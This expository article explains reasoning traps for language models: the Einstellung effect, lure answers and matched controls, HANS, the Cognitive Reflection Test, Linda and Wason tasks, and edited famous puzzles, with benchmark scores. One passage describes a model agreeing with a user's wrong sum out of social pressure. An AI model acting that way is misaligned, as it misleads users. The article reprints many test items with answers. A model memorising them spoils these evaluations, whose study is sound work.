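# Reasoning traps for language models: familiar heuristics applied to the wrong problem

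## What a reasoning trap is

A reasoning trap is a question that looks as if a familiar rule of thumb will solve it but needs a different method. People who test language models write such questions to find out whether a model's answer depends on the problem itself or on its resemblance to older problems. Psychologists had long used similar questions to test people, and the early example usually cited is a set of arithmetic puzzles that Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

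### The water jars

Luchins asked people to work out on paper how to measure a certain amount of water, using three unmarked jars of known size and an unlimited supply. Suppose jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. You fill B, then use it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units, or B − A − 2C. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists nine of the puzzles, including four more after this one that can be solved with the same formula.

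The next puzzle has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does A − C, which is much shorter. The last puzzle has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25. Here the formula leaves 42 units in the jar, but A − C gives 25.

Luchins ran versions of this experiment on thousands of people of all ages and school levels. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that most of an early group of college freshmen kept using the long formula where the short one would do. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) notes that when the formula cannot solve a problem, many practised solvers declare that no solution exists, while newcomers find one quickly. Since newcomers solve the problem easily, the difficulty must come from the practice rather than the problem itself.

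Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German for "attitude". Experience with one method keeps a person from finding a better one, or the only one that works. This happens to experts too. In an experiment described by Ellis and Reingold, strong chess players found a familiar five-move checkmate and then reported that they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one.

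Luchins believed that practicing on more than one problem made no further difference. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to do between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the next two problems | Solved the problem on which the formula fails |
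|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Each group had only about 13 students, so the individual figures are not very reliable, but the overall decline is clear. One practice problem was enough to make most people miss the shortcut, though outright failure became common only after 20 or more.

### Heuristic, trap item, lure answer, matched control

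A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that usually gives the right answer on a familiar kind of problem, and that the solver uses without checking that it applies. For example, the formula B − A − 2C becomes a heuristic for a solver who has used it on a few jar problems.

A *trap item* is a question that triggers a particular heuristic and on which that heuristic gives a wrong answer. By this definition, the puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 is a trap item, but the one with 23, 49 and 3 is not, because the formula still gives the right amount. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, do call puzzles of the second kind "trap" problems, because experience leads people to miss the simple solution. The stricter definition suits tests of language models better, because a needlessly long method that gives the right answer does little harm, and correctness is far easier to mark than elegance.

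The *lure answer* is the specific wrong answer that the heuristic predicts. For the 25-unit puzzle, it is "fill B, pour off A once and C twice". The tester names it before running the test, because almost any mistake can be blamed on some heuristic afterwards. Many tricky questions have no lure answer. In *Learning psychology from riddles*, Bar-Hillel, Noah and Frederick (2018) study riddles they call stumpers, which leave most people with no satisfying answer, right or wrong.

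Other puzzles have so many wrong answers that a failure does not by itself reveal what misled the model. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 618 puzzles from a British quiz show in which players sort sixteen words into four groups. Players can sort the words wrongly in a great many ways. Churchill, Marx and Castro, for example, suggest a group of historical figures that the solution does not contain. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did much worse than expert human players.

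A *matched control* is a near-identical question on which the heuristic gives the right answer. The control for the jar problem keeps the jars at 28, 76 and 3 units but changes the target from 25 units to 42. A trap item and its control form a *minimal pair* when they differ only by a small edit to the fact that decides the answer, as these do. Someone who gets the 42 and then proposes the same pourings for 25 can evidently subtract and understands the task, so the mistake is in the choice of method.

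### Wrong answers with other causes

A wrong answer to a trap item can come from missing knowledge rather than from the trap. For example, mixing a litre of water with a litre of pure alcohol gives slightly less than two litres, because the molecules of the two liquids pack together more closely. The lure answer is two litres, which comes from adding the volumes. A solver who never learned that the volume shrinks will also say two litres, because that is its best available guess. Asking directly whether mixing alcohol and water preserves the total volume separates the two cases. If the solver correctly answers no but still says two litres to the original question, it had the knowledge but didn't use it. In a language model, this is a know-act gap.

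Slips in a long calculation differ from trap failures. The product of 4,387 and 2,916 is 12,792,492, and a solver who loses a carry may write 12,792,392. If you run the same question several times, the wrong digit moves or disappears, and errors are about as common on a control with equally long arithmetic. Trap failures cluster on the lure answer and leave the control unaffected. Greenberg and colleagues excluded participants who miscalculated on the last two practice problems or on the ones that allowed a shortcut, so that arithmetic errors would not be mistaken for rigid thinking.

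Sometimes an error comes from ambiguity in the question. One of the riddles that Bar-Hillel and colleagues used relies on the reader picturing an accountant as a man, when the solution needs a woman. In their first study, 28% of respondents instead explained that "brother" can also mean a friend or a fellow man. The researchers accepted this as consistent with the text, and for their second study they added that the two characters share parents. Rewording a question so that only the intended reading is left, without hinting at the method, and then asking it again should remove errors caused by ambiguity but not trap failures. One rewording may not be enough. In another riddle, a driver sees someone on an unlit road because it is daytime. When the researchers ruled out moonlight, some people began explaining how the driver managed to brake.

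Finally, a model may agree with a user's mistake. For example, a user writes that 17 × 6 is surely 112 and asks for confirmation, and the model agrees, although the answer is 102. This can be tested by removing the user's opinion or replacing it with a different wrong number. If the model's answer changes to match the user's, the cause is social pressure, whereas a reasoning trap still produces the error when the question is worded neutrally. Researchers measure the effect of social pressure separately, as in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Asch conformity is named after Solomon Asch, a psychologist whose subjects often went along with a group's plainly wrong judgments about the lengths of lines.

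### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment it can produce is to come next. A program picks one of the probable ones, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. Generating a paragraph takes a few hundred of these steps.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. They then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers.

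This procedure allows for careful reasoning, but it also helps explain one kind of mistake. If a kind of question nearly always gets the same kind of answer in the training text, the model is likely to give that answer the next time. Luchins's subjects developed their habit over several puzzles, but a language model can already have such a habit from training and fail on the first question. For instance, it might recommend walking to a nearby car wash because short trips are usually best made on foot.

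The intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called its *chain of thought*. Writing it out matters because every word the model writes becomes input for the next. Once a model has written "76 − 28 − 6 = 42", for example, it can compare that 42 with the 25 that the question asks for, which it can't do if it has to answer at once.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, give a small illustration using models that are now old. On six equations such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, GPT-4o got two right when it answered directly and four when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. The larger of two Llama models, from Meta, went from none to three. The study also imitated Luchins by presenting problems of a different kind first. This should have lowered scores, but they rose or stayed the same in nearly every comparison. Haq and colleagues still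 infer a mental set because models writing a chain of thought took three steps when one was enough. That conclusion seems premature, since the longer method can still give the right answer and six questions per condition are too few to settle the matter.

A *reasoning mode* is a setting in which a model produces a long chain of thought before it answers. The model has usually had extra training that rewards chains ending in correct answers. The same model can behave very differently with the mode on and off, so a reported score means little unless the report also says which setting was used.

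*Contamination* is the presence of a test question, or of its famous original, in a model's training text. It can raise or lower the model's score. A model trained on the question and its answer can reproduce the answer without solving the problem. If the training text contains only the famous original and the tester has changed a detail, the memorized answer may become the lure. Psychologists have the same problem with subjects who already know a puzzle. Crooks and McNeil excluded 16 students who had already heard of the water jar problem.

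### HANS and shortcut learning

Trap sets for language models began in earnest with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Models of the time scored well on the standard collection of such pairs, MNLI. McCoy and colleagues suspected that they did so with the help of three heuristics:

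- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words.
- Subsequence: assume that it entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: assume that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept".

For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model that only compares words gets this right. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", but all the words still match, so the same model wrongly predicts entailment. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, and the heuristic succeeds on half of them and fails on the other half.

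A model trained on MNLI could be expected to learn the lexical overlap heuristic, because 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another crude rule about the word "not". Because the heuristic is right so often, training does little to push the model toward a better rule. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern that suffices for the training data instead of the ability the data were supposed to teach. McCoy and colleagues mention an image-recognition network that labels a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars tended to appear with people in its training pictures.

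They tested four models, including BERT, a Google model that was then state of the art and scored 84% on MNLI. All four were almost always correct where the heuristics give the right label, but where the heuristics give the wrong one, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

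The models' errors probably didn't come from a lack of grammatical knowledge. McCoy and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by using only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the training data in every construction the test required. BERT had also done well in separate tests of subject–verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects. The sentences weren't too hard to judge, either. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%). The models made almost all their errors on one kind, which would be expected from a heuristic but not from general difficulty.

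Retraining on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like examples largely fixed the problem. But when the added examples included passive sentences that do not entail their hypothesis but none that do, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means no entailment.

BERT is old and tiny by present standards, and its scores are not evidence about the models of 2026, but the worry remains. *MedEinst* (2026) tests medical diagnosis on cases where a subtle piece of evidence should overturn the obvious answer. It reports a "bias trap rate" of 60.90% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, significantly higher than for less capable models, and interprets this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to the Einstellung effect. The paper also proposes its own system as the remedy, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

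## Problems with a tempting wrong answer

Psychologists who study human judgement have a set of questions that many people get wrong in the same way. These questions are useful for testing language models because testers know the tempting wrong answer in advance and can compare a model's errors with people's. But the questions are well known, so they are probably in the models' training data.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

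Shane Frederick, who also worked on the stumpers described earlier, published the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in 2005. It has three questions.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, which comes from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 as if the bat cost $1.00, not $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball did cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

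If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine takes five minutes to make one widget and all 100 work at the same time. The tempting wrong answer, 100 minutes, continues the pattern of equal numbers.

A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? People who say day 24 halve the time because the question halves the area, which would be right if the patch grew by the same area each day. Because it doubles daily, it covered half the lake on day 47, one day before it covered the whole lake. On day 24 it covered about one part in 17 million.

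Semantic illusions are similar to these puzzles, but verbal. The best-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The tempting answer is two, but Noah took the animals, not Moses. The heuristic is to accept a question's assumptions if its parts roughly fit together. These questions need no arithmetic, so a wrong answer can't come from weak mathematics.

### Linda, the taxi and the four cards

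Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Is she more likely to be (a) a bank teller, or (b) a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people prefer (b), which fits the description better. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so (b) can't be more probable. In symbols, P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller), and the last factor is at most 1. The heuristic, called representativeness, judges how probable something is by how well it matches a description. (Some people may read (a) as "a bank teller who is not a feminist", and on that reading (b) can be a sensible choice.)

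In the taxi problem, a cab is involved in an accident at night. Of the city's cabs, 85% are green and 15% blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue? The lure answer is 80%. The right answer divides the chance of a correct "blue" report by the chance of any "blue" report:

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29, or about 41%.

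The mistake is to use the witness's reliability as the answer and ignore how rare blue cabs are, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so 12 of the 29 "blue" reports are right. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites evidence that using whole numbers like these reduces base-rate neglect in both people and models, so a tester who words the problem that way sets a weaker trap. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, note that base-rate neglect in people varies with the context and that several experiments found the opposite error.

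In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. You have to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, because either could turn out to have a D on one side and no 3 on the other. Most people choose D, but far more of them add the 3 than the 7. The 3 can't break the rule, whatever is on its back, because the rule allows other letters to be paired with a 3. One explanation of the error is that people look for cases that confirm the rule, and another is that they pick the cards named in the rule. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved versions like this less than half the time, according to Lampinen and colleagues.

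### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave questions with a tempting wrong answer to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 455 people. All the models are now obsolete, so the scores are of historical interest only, but the design is still useful.

To avoid testing the models on questions from their training data, the researchers used 200 new ones, 50 for each of the three CRT types and 50 semantic illusions. They generated the bat-and-ball and machine questions automatically, and freelancers who did not know the hypothesis wrote the rest. In one question from a preprint of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski), a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera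 costs 20 cents, but the tempting wrong answer is 40. Another question asks how long four people need to tailor four jackets if seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours.

The researchers scored every answer by hand as correct, intuitive (the tempting wrong answer) or atypical (any other failure). For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when was the cave half full? The correct answer is day 59 and the intuitive one is day 30. GPT-1 replied "a lot", which counts as atypical.

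For the semantic illusions, the researchers also checked whether wrong answers came from missing knowledge. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. If the model didn't know the church was in Barcelona, they reclassified its original answer from intuitive to atypical.

These are the results on the 150 CRT questions:

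| | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smaller models mostly failed to understand the questions. Nearly all of GPT-3-curie's correct answers were to machine questions, which a model can get right by repeating the most frequent number in the text, as the smaller models tended to do. The larger GPT-3-davinci-003 understood the questions well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and did so more often than people. It also gave the tempting wrong answer to 72% of the semantic illusions, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly.

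Weak arithmetic doesn't explain the GPT-3 errors. A related preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), removed the feature that triggers each heuristic. GPT-3-davinci-003 then got every bat-and-ball question right without the phrase "more than", 86% of the machine questions right when the numbers no longer formed a neat series, and 98% of the lily-pad questions right when nothing doubled. These edits work as matched controls, since dropping "more than" makes simple subtraction the right method.

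The tempting answer is not the main error on every classic task, though. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested models of the same period and found that most of their wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made the human-like error most often, in 21.7% of its responses. A tester who counts every wrong answer as a trap failure would badly overstate the effect of the traps.

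ChatGPT improved on GPT-3 partly because it usually wrote out its reasoning, which GPT-3 did not. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its lure answers fell from 80% to 29%, but atypical answers, which were wrong in other ways, rose from 15% to 43%. When they told ChatGPT-4 to give only the shortest possible answer, it still got 88% right, with 10% lure answers. ChatGPT-3.5 also did about as well without writing out its reasoning as with it.

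So the later models could often get the answer without writing out the steps, perhaps in part because their training data included many similar puzzles. The new questions changed the objects and numbers but kept the structure, and each type has a short formula. The answer to the machine question is the time given, and the answer to the lily pad question is one less than the total. For the bat and ball, the answer is half of what is left after subtracting the price difference from the total. When the researchers put solved examples before each question, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% on the machine questions after two examples, and from 12% to 92% on the lily pads after seven. The bat and ball took 30 examples to reach 78%.

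A model that has learned these formulas answers correctly without checking any more than before, much like BERT when it replaced one shortcut with another. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have solved the questions "from memory". They consider this less likely for the semantic illusions, which seems right, because a question about whale gills and one about the Sagrada Família share no formula.

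### Reasoning or recall

If a model has only learned the formulas, it should fail when a question keeps its familiar wording but needs a different method. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. The researchers asked every model to think step by step and ran each set of questions three times.

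The altered bat-and-ball questions replace the two prices with two distances that share a stretch of path, so adding the distances counts that stretch twice. In the altered machine questions, people walk together instead of working together, and a hundred people walk no further in an hour than one person does. The altered lily-pad questions replace the doubling with a constant daily increase, so halving the time is now correct.

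| Question type | Models, original | Models, altered | People on the altered version | Model errors that reuse the old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 99.1% | 1.5% | 14% lower | 95.9% |
| Machines | 73.3% | 27.5% | Higher | 52.8% |
| Lily pads | 86.8% | 12.5% | Higher | 51.4% |

(The machine scores are averages of the five models' separate results.)

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training text instead of reasoning about the mathematics. The altered bat-and-ball questions were harder than the originals, so even a careful reasoner would score lower on them. The fall looks most dramatic for this type because the score on the originals was near-perfect. People also did worse on the altered versions, and the researchers acknowledge that the overlap makes the problem more complex. But people found the other two types easier after the change,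 and the models' scores still collapsed. The human comparison is weak, since it consists of five colleagues from the laboratory who each answered a fifth of the questions, but steady growth is clearly easier than exponential growth.

The wrong answers are better evidence than the scores because difficulty alone should produce varied mistakes. About half of the errors on the two easier types, and nearly all of those on the first type, came from using the original method.

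A second experiment kept the lily-pad principle and changed the numbers. For example, if infections triple every three days and reach a whole city after 36 days, when had they reached 1/27 of it? Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the answer is three triplings, or nine days, earlier, on day 27. The models averaged 86.8% on the original questions, 53.1% on questions like this, and 20.9% when letters replaced some of the numbers. People's scores did not fall significantly. The results are harder to interpret than those of the first experiment, because the new questions need more steps and the old formula, "subtract one", is a clear lure in only some of them.

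Ma and colleagues also tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model with a reasoning mode. Changing the numbers made no significant difference to its performance, so it can't have been reciting memorized answers and must have been able to work out exponential growth for numbers it had not seen. But it scored only 10.0% when the structure changed, and on average 82.5% of its errors came from treating the altered question as the original, so it seems to have been applying a heuristic. The result gives less support to the paper's broader claim that neither chain of thought nor further training can fundamentally improve a model's grasp of mathematics, since o1-preview had already overcome the weakness with new numbers.

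### Names and beliefs

Another way to look for recall is to change a detail that doesn't affect the logic. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) define *token bias* as a predictable shift in a model's answers after such a change. (A token is a word or word fragment that a model reads or writes.) They generated new conjunction problems like Linda's, along with other logic questions, and compared models' answers to the original and altered versions of each.

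The comparison depends on the pairs where the model gets one version right and the other wrong. Let n₁₂ be the number of pairs where only the original is right, and n₂₁ the number where only the altered version is right. If the change makes no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. The test statistic is

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

With 40 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second, z is −30/√50, or about −4.2, which would almost never happen by chance. The test counts only pairs where the model gets one problem right and the other wrong, so it detects a bias even in a model that is accurate overall.

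In one test, Jiang and colleagues put a solved example before the question, either the Linda problem or the same problem about a man called Bob. In one case they print, GPT-4 answered the new question correctly after the Linda example but wrongly after the Bob example. Another test replaced a celebrity with an unknown person, changing Taylor Swift to Lauren. They conclude that most models' success on the classic problems depends largely on recognizing surface patterns.

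Some of Jiang and colleagues' changes support this better than others. GPT-4 and Claude solved a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses less often when the horses were replaced with other animals. Changing horses to bunnies doesn't make the puzzle harder, so familiarity is the likely cause. A third kind of change is weaker evidence. In one problem, Kai is a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage, and the second option says that he is a law enforcement worker who also joins cultural preservation groups. In the altered version, he learns the ukulele instead of joining these groups. The wrong answer is much more tempting in the first version, so a fallible reasoner might well do worse on it. Jiang and colleagues assume that someone who truly reasons would make only random slips, unaffected by such details, but people don't meet that standard either.

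Lampinen and colleagues studied this influence in people and models. They call it a *content effect*, meaning that reasoning is more accurate when the logical answer agrees with what the reasoner already believes. For example, people often accept the argument "All students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays." The argument is invalid because the essay writers might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". The heuristic is to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The essay version is a trap item, and the professor version is its matched control, because disbelieving its conclusion leads to the right verdict.

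The study used newly written problems and tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. All of them, like the human participants, judged arguments more accurately when belief and logic agreed. On a simpler task, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", belief had no significant effect on the accuracy of people or models. Realistic content also helped with Wason's cards. If the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people see that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Three of the five models showed a clear advantage from realistic content, and the other two showed a marginal one.

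A model can answer correctly by relying on believable content instead of the logic. A test made up only of everyday rules will therefore overstate how well the model handles the logic.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Frederick's three questions no longer separate strong models. ChatGPT-4 already scored 96% on new versions in 2023, and four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested got every unaltered bat-and-ball question right. Scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, and they would be of little use for ranking those models because older ones already scored close to the maximum. Some researchers have changed the task. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked eight frontier models to invent four new CRT questions, criticize their failures and try again.

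The evidence on Linda and the taxi is thinner and mostly concerns older models. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that models including ChatGPT-4 and Mistral often chose the conjunction, and that their answers to identical prompts varied. A tester who asks only once can't tell this variation from a stable error. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. The description states the answer, yet the paper prints o1's solution as an example of "reasoning delirium". On base rates, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed close to people, though in a more rule-based and rigid way.

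Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, tested models on a version of Wason's task with the rule that passengers flying out of the US must present a passport. In runs from August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the English version every time, Claude Sonnet 4 in 98.3% of runs and GPT-4o in about 85%, compared with 19% of people. In Russian, Gemini and Claude solved it every time, but GPT-4o dropped to 45.3%. The prompt included an instruction to treat the task as new, but this can't remove anything from a model's training.

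In the same study, the models did much worse on the simpler question of whether "yes" or "no" is the more common English word. GPT-4o correctly chose "no" in only 3.5% of runs, and the best model, Gemini, did so in 34.5%. The study didn't separately test what the models knew about word frequencies, so these errors may reflect a gap in knowledge rather than a trap failure.

The passport rule has the everyday content that makes Wason's task easier. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) compared how models with openly available weights handled 80 rules about what someone must or must not do and 80 arbitrary rules about cards. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right two cards. The table shows some of the results from prompts without solved examples. Only the first three models use a reasoning mode.

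| Model | "Must" rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Abe and colleagues also put negations into the rules to find out which heuristic the models used. An uppercase letter can break the rule "if one side has an odd number, the other does not have an uppercase letter", so a model that picks cards that would confirm the rule should not choose it, while a model that picks whatever the rule mentions will. On arbitrary rules, Gemma 3 27B chose the rule-breaking letter or symbol 80% of the time when the rule mentioned it, and 5% of the time when it did not. This suggests *matching bias*, the habit of choosing the cards a rule names and ignoring the word "not".

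The larger reasoning models made a different error on the arbitrary rules. They nearly always chose the two correct cards but sometimes added a third, possibly because of the wording. One rule says that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not contain a word for a feeling. The cards show a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The official answer is the percent sign and "Sad", but both gpt-oss models also chose "Fast". That card shows no musical note, so a feeling word on its back would break the rule. In the example prompt they print, Abe and colleagues never say that each card has a symbol on one side and a word or colour on the other, which would rule out a feeling word on the back of "Fast".

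The errors of gpt-oss-120b fit this explanation. It added a card in 40% to 45% of cases for the two rule patterns where a literal reading can require the extra card, and in at most 10% for the other two. Some of the gap between "must" rules and arbitrary ones may come from the prompt rather than the models' logic. In his original instructions, Wason told people that every card had a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a new version for language models should include the same statement.

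## Famous puzzles changed so that the known answer is wrong

The altered lily-pad questions from Ma and colleagues use a method that works on almost any famous puzzle. The tester takes a puzzle that appears all over the web with its solution, changes a few words or a number so that the answer changes, and checks whether the model gives the old answer. The heuristic is to reuse the published solution of the puzzle that the question resembles. The old answer is the lure, and the unedited puzzle is the matched control.

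As with the lily pads, many of these edits make the puzzle easier, so difficulty can't explain a failure on the edited version.

### Monty Hall, the chameleons and the trolley

In the Monty Hall problem, there is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to show a goat, then lets you switch. Switching wins two times in three. In 300 games, you would pick the car about 100 times and a goat about 200 times. When you pick a goat, the host has to show the other one, so switching wins those 200 games and loses the other 100.

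Suppose the host doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. Out of 300 games, you pick the car in 100, and in those he always reveals a goat. You pick a goat in the other 200, and he reveals the car in half of them. Those 100 games don't count, because in the puzzle he revealed a goat. Switching wins 100 of the remaining 200 games, so the chance of winning by switching is 1/2.

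A tester who uses this version has to ask for the probability. A model that is only asked whether to switch can repeat the usual advice to switch without being wrong, because switching does no harm at even odds.

cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, collected dozens of edited puzzles and paradoxes, including a reversed Monty Hall problem with two cars and one donkey. The host opens another door and reveals a car. If he knows what is behind the doors, your first pick is still a car two times in three, so you should stay. According to cpldcpu (the username of the collection's maintainer), most models come up with a strategy for winning the donkey. The prompt doesn't mention what the host knows, and if he opened the door at random, the odds would be even. Adding that he knows would make switching clearly wrong.

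The chameleon puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become one colour. The numbers 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third. Adding two changes a remainder in the same way as taking one away, so each meeting lowers all three remainders by one, with 0 becoming 2. The remainders therefore always differ from each other. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two groups would both be at zero and have equal remainders, which is impossible.

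*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* changes the 13 to 15. The purple and yellow groups are now equal, so they can pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. cpldcpu adds one word, making them five *dead* people. Pulling the lever would now kill someone and save nobody, so a model that argues for saving five lives has missed the change. However, the original puzzle is a poor matched control because people disagree about the right answer.

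Other prompts in the collection have clearer answers. In a room of 30 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 71%. The edited question is about the chance that at least two do *not* share one, which is practically 100%. In another prompt, 50 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The 50 machines make one widget a minute, so 100 machines make two a minute and need 50 minutes, whereas the answer to the familiar version is 5 minutes.

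A third prompt is based on a puzzle about four people who must cross a bridge at night. They share one torch, and at most two can cross at a time, at the slower person's pace. With crossing times of 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes, they can all get across in 17 minutes. The prompt changes the 2 to a 3, which raises the minimum to 20 minutes, but keeps the 17-minute limit, so the task is impossible.

At least one prompt in the collection is not strictly a trap item, because the familiar solution still works. It describes the usual farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, but asks only how to get the goat across the river. The farmer can just take the goat. Every model that cpldcpu tried gave the long solution to the original puzzle, which also gets the goat across, much as Luchins's formula still solves the 20-unit jar puzzle.

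In January 2025 cpldcpu wrote that models had improved steadily on these prompts, especially since o1.

### How far scores fall

Unpuzzles, the dataset that contains the edited chameleon puzzle, pairs 97 well-known puzzles with versions that a small edit has made trivial. In one of the originals, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on. At the end, the ten lockers whose numbers are perfect squares are open. In the edited version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers are open, but the lure answer is still 10.

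Four people marked the answers by hand, because some solutions are strategies instead of numbers.

| Model | Puzzles | Unpuzzles | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
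| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |

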